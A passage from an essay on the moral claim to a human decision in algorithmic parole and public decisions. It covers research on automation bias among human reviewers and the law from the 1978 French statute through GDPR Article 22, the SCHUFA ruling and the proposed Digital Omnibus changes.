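In the first arrangement, a person makes the decision with advice from a machine. The board member reads the file, hears the prisoner, and learns from a program that about one in four people with her record robs again. He still has to decide whether that justifies another year in prison. He can grasp the reasons, act on them and explain them, so he can fully satisfy the claim as long as he doesn't simply defer to the forecast.

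An agency might instead have the machine draft each decision and a person approve it. If an official has 40 drafts to check in an eight-hour day, he has 12 minutes for each, including the time to read the file. Suppose he can approve a draft with one click but must justify every rejection to his supervisor. He then has the power to release the prisoner but an incentive not to look for grounds to do so. If he did read everything and make up his own mind, the machine's draft would only be advice, and the agency would save much less time.

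The remaining option is to let the machine decide and give people who object an appeal to a human judge. This satisfies a prisoner's claim if the judge hears her case afresh and may release her, but not if he may only check that the agency followed its procedure. Even with a full rehearing, she waits in prison until the judge hears her case, and prisoners who don't appeal never get a human judge. Appeals also correct only wrongful refusals, since nobody appeals against her own release. In the invented figures, the machine wrongly refuses 900 people and wrongly releases 600. If one in ten of those 900 appealed and all of them won, appeals would correct 90 of the machine's 1,500 mistakes.

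An automated system that only advises the official who decides can satisfy the claim for everyone, and an appeal that a person decides afresh can satisfy it for those who ask. Having an official approve the system's decisions satisfies the claim only if the official does far more than sign off on them.

### How reviewers behave

Green, then at the University of Michigan, examined 41 laws, guidance documents and other policies on human oversight of public algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions that are "solely" automated, 14 stress human discretion, and seven require oversight to be "meaningful". He argues that none of these approaches protects people reliably.

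Restrictions on solely automated decisions miss most of the controversial systems, because a person already makes the final decision in fields such as criminal justice. They also give agencies an incentive to add a person who does nothing. Policies that rely on human discretion require people to tell a system's good advice from bad, but many experiments have found automation bias, a tendency to trust such systems too much. Police in London who supervised live facial recognition judged its matches correct three times as often as they were. In Detroit, police arrested a man because of a match that was plainly wrong.

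Later experiments show how large the effect can be. In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced readers rated about 80 per cent correctly when the suggestion was right and 20 per cent when it was wrong. Even the most experienced fell from 82 to 46 per cent. When Ujué Agudo and colleagues (2024) had people judge defendants in simulated cases, wrong advice harmed their judgments most if they saw it before forming their own view. A parole agency could therefore have board members write down a provisional decision before they see the score.

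Human reviewers may defer too readily to advice in general, not especially to advice from machines. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023) ran three experiments in the Netherlands with 605, 904 and 1,345 participants; those in the third were civil servants. They found no overall tendency to follow an algorithm more than a human expert who gave the same advice.

American judges often err the other way. Green cites evidence that they frequently overrule recommendations to release defendants, and that they are often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score. Some overruling could reflect moral understanding. A judge who thinks a risk is too great to impose on the public is deciding something the score doesn't settle, and a researcher who counts that decision as an error assumes the judge decided wrongly. But no such judgement justifies treating the same risk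 as more serious when the defendant is Black.

Human involvement sometimes helps a good deal. Green mentions an evaluation of a child welfare program in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which found that staff overrode many of the program's errors. In Michigan, a system called MiDAS marked 40,195 unemployment claims as fraudulent between 2013 and 2015. According to Huq's essay, about 85 per cent of these findings, or roughly 34,000, were false. When people worked with the system, about 44 per cent were false, which Huq calls not much better than flipping a coin. The comparison is a little unfair, because most claimants are honest and a coin would have accused mostly honest people, but 44 per cent is still a high error rate.

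Most of this research is about accuracy, but over-reliance also matters to the claim, since an official who simply follows the machine is not using his own understanding.

The policies that require "meaningful" oversight come closer to what the prisoner wants. Green finds that they call for a reviewer who can overrule the system, understands how it works, and weighs all the relevant information himself. None of these policies defines the standard precisely, so an agency can easily claim to have met it. Green would instead require agencies to justify using an algorithm in writing, show evidence that the proposed oversight works, and win public approval before they start. These requirements would have stopped some bad systems, but they would help this prisoner only if the agency also had to show that its reviewers read the files.

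The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, has similar doubts. Simmons & Simmons' *EDPS Publishes Report on Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* summarises its list of mistaken assumptions. One is that a system will meet only the conditions its designers foresaw. In 2016 a Tesla on autopilot failed to detect a white lorry against a bright sky, and the crash was fatal. Human reviewers are there partly to handle unforeseen cases, but they can do so only if they notice them.

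### From the French statute to Article 22

The legal right to a human decision began with a French data protection statute of 1978. It barred courts from basing any judgement of human conduct on an automated profile of someone's personality. Administrators and companies could use such profiles, but not as the sole basis for judging someone's conduct. Because the statute covered judgements of conduct, its scope was close to that of the claim. It was stricter on courts than most later laws were.

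The EU's Data Protection Directive of 1995 extended the idea across Europe in a changed form. It covered decisions that had legal or similarly significant effects and were based solely on automated processing that evaluated personal aspects such as creditworthiness, reliability or performance at work. In 1992, while drafting the directive, the European Commission had warned that officials may give a machine's result too much weight because it looks objective, and so abdicate their own responsibility. But the word "solely" meant that the directive did not cover decisions made by such officials.

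Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation replaced this rule in 2018. It has exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, people can still obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. A separate directive applies similar restrictions to criminal law enforcement, including the prisoner's case.

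In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice narrowed the gap left by the word "solely" in Article 22. In *SCHUFA* (case C-634/21), a bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave her a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated scores and that the bank decided. The Court held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. It also read Article 22 as a ban that has exceptions but applies whether or not anyone invokes it.

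The court looked at what actually produced the refusal, which is the right place to look for operative reasons, but its judgment leaves harder cases open. Research for Change's blog post *Hidden Risks of Automated Decision-Making* points out that Article 22 does not directly address decisions made in several steps. For example, a program might only sort prisoners' files and send the less promising ones to the back of the queue. *Another View on Article 22 GDPR* would distinguish simply not selecting someone for a transaction, which it treats as too minor for the article, from ranking or flagging her in a way that affects her later opportunities.

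In November 2025 the Commission proposed to loosen the contract exception as part of the Digital Omnibus package. At present, a company may have to show that it needs to automate a decision. Under the proposal, it could automate the decision even if a human could have made it. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The Digital Omnibus and EU data governance*, objects that a company could then make automation "necessary" by designing its service around it. EDRi (2026), the network of digital rights groups she works for, fears that automated decisions will become normal in employment and credit while human intervention becomes a formality.

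In *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), EDRi welcomed an early Council text that appeared to drop the change. But a later draft of the Council's position, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), dated 22 June, restored the point that a human alternative does not rule out automation. According to Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap Data Protection Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026), the Council agreed its position on 21 October, and negotiations were still waiting for the European Parliament in late November. Article 22 therefore remained unchanged.

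In the United Kingdom, a 2025 act allows most fully automated decisions with safeguards, whereas the EU still bans them by default, as the law firm Hogan Lovells notes. *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report by the law firm Shoosmiths for London's councils, points out that human review has two roles in British law. It helps determine whether a decision counts as solely automated, and it is also a duty under data protection law. An agency could therefore use the same official either to avoid the rules on automated decisions or to comply with them.

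These rules protect a person from having no human involved in her case, and they give her a chance to answer. That chance matters to the more modest version of the claim, which requires a judge to listen and be able to change his mind. But none of the rules requires the official to grasp why the decision is right, so one who considers her reply for five minutes and sees no moral significance in it may well have complied.

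### Emerging or failing?

Shany, a law professor at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, thinks the right is well on its way to becoming a human right. He points to China's data protection law of 2021, American state laws, and an African Union convention that took effect in June 2023 with 15 parties. A revised Council of Europe convention needed 38 ratifications to take effect and had 31 by December 2023. Portugal, Spain and Italy had put the right into non-binding charters.

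Shany argues that new human rights usually gain recognition through moral claims, an analysis of the problem and broad political support. Lawmakers have made many moral claims about arbitrary power, discrimination, participation and dignity, and about machines without empathy that judge people's "data shadows". They have seldom claimed that states broadly agree, though Shany expects this to change. He also accepts that the details are unsettled, including how much a human has to do.

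This is good evidence that governments want to promise something of the kind, but weaker evidence that people have a moral claim to it. Shany (2023) describes his project in *The Case for a New Right to a Human Decision* as mostly a study of how others have justified the right. Empathy comes closest to the claim among the justifications he lists, but it is not quite the same as understanding moral reasons.

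In the 2026 paper *The Right to a Human Decision*, Oxford law professor Jeremias Adams-Prassl reviews the motives for Article 22, from accurate decisions to individual dignity, and concludes that the right "has failed on all counts". He would replace a general right to humans in the loop with human involvement "before, after, and above the loop", meaning at points other than the individual decision.

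Both assessments could be right, since legislators can copy a law that doesn't work. The failure of Article 22 doesn't refute the claim, because Article 22 never required anybody to understand the prisoner's case. Adams-Prassl's alternative might not satisfy the claim either, because people who design the system or supervise it from above may do excellent work without hearing of the prisoner. She would then depend on what happens after the decision.

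Whether she gets a judge also depends on the form of the right. *The right to human decision*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, compares a right to contest a machine's decision before a human reviewer, a right to opt out of machine decisions beforehand, and a rule that excludes machines from some decisions. A right to contest gives her a judge only after the machine has decided, and a right to opt out gives her one only if she knows to ask. Exclusion gives everyone a human decider from the start, but it also denies a machine decision to prisoners who would prefer one, and it may stop the board from using the forecast.

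An opt-out fits a claim that people can waive, provided the agency asks every prisoner instead of waiting for her to find the form. Exclusion suits sentencing better, if condemnation is partly the community's business. The paper also warns that human and machine decisions are hard to tell apart, and that hybrid deciders will make this harder. That problem affects the claim less, because the claim depends on whether the decider grasps the reasons and acts on them. But an inspector can check whether a person signed a letter much more easily than whether he understood it.

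Huq's essay proposes appeals that challenge the whole system, not just one person's result. An auditor or ombudsman would ask whether the designers had accepted a high error rate, whether the errors fell mainly on vulnerable groups, and whether better technology was available. Huq thinks individual appeals could even add errors if wealthy families persuaded reviewers to raise correct marks. An auditor who found that a parole system misjudged women with early convictions could have the error corrected for all of them, including those who would never have appealed.

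However, the auditor would have no reason to read the letter from this prisoner's sister. If the claim holds for parole, the agency needs both an audit to find out how far it can trust the forecasts and board members with enough time to decide what follows from them in this prisoner's case.
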